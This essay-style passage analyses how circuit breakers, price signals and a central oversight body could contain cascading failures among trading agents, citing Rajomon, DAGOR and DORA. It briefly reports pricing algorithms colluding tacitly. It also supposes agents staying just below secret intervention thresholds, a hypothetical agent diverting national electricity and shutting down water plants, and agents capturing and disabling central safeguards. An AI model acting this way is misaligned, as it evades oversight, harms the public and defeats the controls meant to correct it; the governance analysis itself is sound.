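A warning helps more if it reaches the firms where the excess orders begin. But sending more messages during an overload is risky. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018), on the Chinese messaging service, points out that overloaded services may drop the messages meant to relieve them. WeChat's overload control system, DAGOR, therefore uses very little coordination.

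*Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues, 2025) avoids extra messages by attaching the warning to ordinary replies. Each client earns tokens at a set rate and attaches some to every request. Each service sets a price for each type of request and refuses any request with too few tokens. The service raises the price in proportion to the excess delay when requests queue for longer than a set limit, and lowers it one token at a time when the wait falls below half that limit.

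A service then adds the highest price among the services it depends on to its own price, and includes the total in some of its replies (20% in the example given). Suppose a client attaches five tokens to a login request that needs two other services, which have just raised their prices to seven and eight. Both refuse the request. The login service adds eight to its own price and sends the total to the client, which holds back further requests until it has enough tokens to cover it.

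Rajomon's prices would suit firms that want to keep their suppliers secret. A retailer could learn from the prices that orders for delivery are congested and orders for collection aren't, without learning which carrier is responsible.

Xing and colleagues compared several systems on a simulated hotel-booking service. Demand rose suddenly from 4,000 to 10,000 requests a second, and a reply counted as useful only if it arrived in time.

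| System | Who limits the load | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rajomon | Every service and client | Useful replies recovered to 5,000 a second within two seconds |
| DAGOR | Each service and its direct callers | 5,000 replies a second, but most were late |
| Breakwater | The front service and its clients | Began to respond after two to four seconds, then settled below 4,000 useful replies a second |
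| TopFull | A central controller at the front | No service for four seconds, then a slow recovery |

DAGOR refused requests only one step before the bottleneck, so the services further up kept working on all 10,000 requests a second, half of which then failed. Rajomon held most of the excess back at the clients, so little work was wasted. This result is good evidence for passing warnings beyond the immediate neighbour, although Xing and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival systems and controlled every service in the test.

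Rajomon also assumes honest clients. Without that assumption, each server would have to check that a client had earned the tokens it was spending. Between firms, somebody would have to issue tokens that retailers, suppliers and carriers all accept, because a retailer that could create its own tokens would always be served first.

### Would competitors tell the truth?

Whether to believe a signal depends on what its sender gains from it. A supplier that asks for fewer orders gives up sales, so a retailer can usually believe it. A supplier that claims to have recovered gets orders back, so it has a reason to claim this too early. But if the claim is false, the next test call will fail, and a breaker that doubles its open time after each failed test will then hold back orders for longer. A retailer could also record how often each supplier's stated waiting times turn out to be right, and ignore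 the times given by suppliers that are usually wrong.

A supplier can more easily abuse the claim that its capacity is temporarily reduced. If its agent is broken, it could attach that claim to every failure, and a breaker that exempts such refusals would never trip. The retailer should exempt them only for a limited time. If a supplier refuses most orders for an hour, the breaker should open regardless of the reason the supplier gives.

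Honest signals can also cause harm. Polli and colleagues warn against giving untrusted parties any capacity information that could help someone overload a server. A supplier could also use such information to raise its prices when its two rivals are full. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing market signals. A supplier would do better to tell each customer that customer's limit than to publish its total capacity.

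Customers can also lie by marking routine orders as urgent, but the right payment rules can make this unprofitable. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) tested a market in which agents report how much they value a service. One agent at a time misreported while the others told the truth, and on average every misreport left the agent worse off. The experiment did not test claims about overload, and such a market needs someone to set and collect the payments.

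### A central body with graded breakers

*Distributional AGI Safety*, from Google DeepMind, proposes a central body that would track transactions, dependencies and information flows among all the agents in a market. The body could discover that three suppliers use the same carrier, which no retailer can see. It could also add up capacity across firms. When breakers cut off a weakened supplier and created a shortage, it could have told the retailers to move only the 40 orders that the supplier couldn't fill.

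The body could also raise transaction fees or restrict only one part of the market, as steps between the rate limits on single agents and the market-wide pause. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions, a single group of agents taking over resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The exact triggers would be secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a published threshold. But secrecy would make it hard for an honest firm to plan for an intervention or show that one was unjustified.

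Every agent would need a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner before it could enter the market. Retailers could then apply their limits to the owner, which would help when a faulty agent returns under a new name.

A central body would add delay. Xing and colleagues note that a tool for tracing requests across a large system can take up to 15 seconds to pass on its data. That is slow for software services, as TopFull's four-second outage shows, but it may be acceptable for orders, since the retailer's breaker in the ten-minute outage took 22 seconds to trip. The central body would also need time to decide whether an anomaly justified stopping other people's business.

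Firms might lose less trading time to mistaken pauses of the whole market than to false trips on individual links. If the central body wrongly paused the market for one hour a year, every link would be down for that hour. With the detector that checked 200 counterparties every hour, false trips took down each link for about 70 hours a year. However, a retailer that loses one link can often buy from someone else, while during a pause it can't buy from anyone.

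The disruption also outlasts the pause. If suppliers normally run at 70% of capacity and all the delayed orders come back, an hour's pause leaves a backlog of 0.7 hours of work. Suppliers have 30% of their capacity spare to clear it, so catching up takes 2.3 hours. If they normally run at 90%, it takes nine hours. Firms would have to resume orders gradually, or every agent would send its delayed orders at once.

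*The Law of Stop* (2026) presents a hypothetical case with a more serious aftermath. An agent diverts a country's electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. A central body would therefore have to decide in advance which activity is essential, and it might decide wrongly.

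The most serious objection, which *Distributional AGI Safety* itself raises, is that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture the central infrastructure and then disable its safeguards or use them to harm others. A corrupt or hacked central body could cut off any firm in the market, while a corrupt retailer can cut off only its own suppliers.

Such a body also needs authority over all the firms involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes shared environments, where organisations accept common rules, from open ones with no governing authority. A marketplace that hosts both buyers and sellers could make graded breakers a condition of membership, but nobody could impose them on agents that deal directly with each other over the Internet.

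### A central rule with local switches

Article 9 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion. The article leaves each firm to decide whether to cut a connection.

Other articles require some of what a firm needs to decide well. Firms must map the links between their systems, assess the risks that they and other financial firms pose to each other, and set alert thresholds. They must have plans to tell clients and counterparts about major incidents. Most must test their recovery plans at least once a year, including the move to backup systems. Hospitals that had practised moving their claims to another processor would have coped better when Change Healthcare went down.

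Article 9 doesn't limit how many firms may disconnect from the same provider at once, or set a minimum level of disturbance they should tolerate first. If every bank cut off a healthy payment provider because of the same false report, they could all be complying with the article. A similar law for agents could add that minimum and a plan for gradual reconnection. The article's word "segmented" is useful because it allows a firm to cut off one function and keep the rest.

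### Which degree of coordination helps with which problem

| How breakers make a cascade worse | Common local rules | Signals between neighbours | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders overload the remaining suppliers | Partly, if fewer customers leave at once | Yes, if suppliers state honest limits | Yes, if it knows total capacity |
| One firm's refusals trip the next breaker | Partly, through higher tolerance | Yes, if refusals give a reason | Probably too slow |
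| Breakers all test at the same moment | Yes, with random delays | Partly, with staggered waiting times | Rarely needed |
| Retries keep an overload going | Yes, with retry budgets that shrink as failures rise | Yes, with an instruction not to retry | Probably too slow |
| Many breakers make the same mistake | Partly, with caps on cut-offs | No, and signals may spread the mistake | Partly, if it has independent evidence |
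| False trips break long chains of deals | Partly, with a minimum tolerance | Partly, if firms report broken links | Yes, if it can see and restore links |

Shared mistakes are the hardest to deal with at any level. If a thousand retailers' agents misread the same report and cut off a healthy supplier, a warning passed between neighbours may lead more of them to do the same. A central body could notice that the supplier was still delivering the right goods on time. But if it judged suppliers with the same language model as the retailers, it might make the same mistake and replace their separate cut-offs with an official ban.
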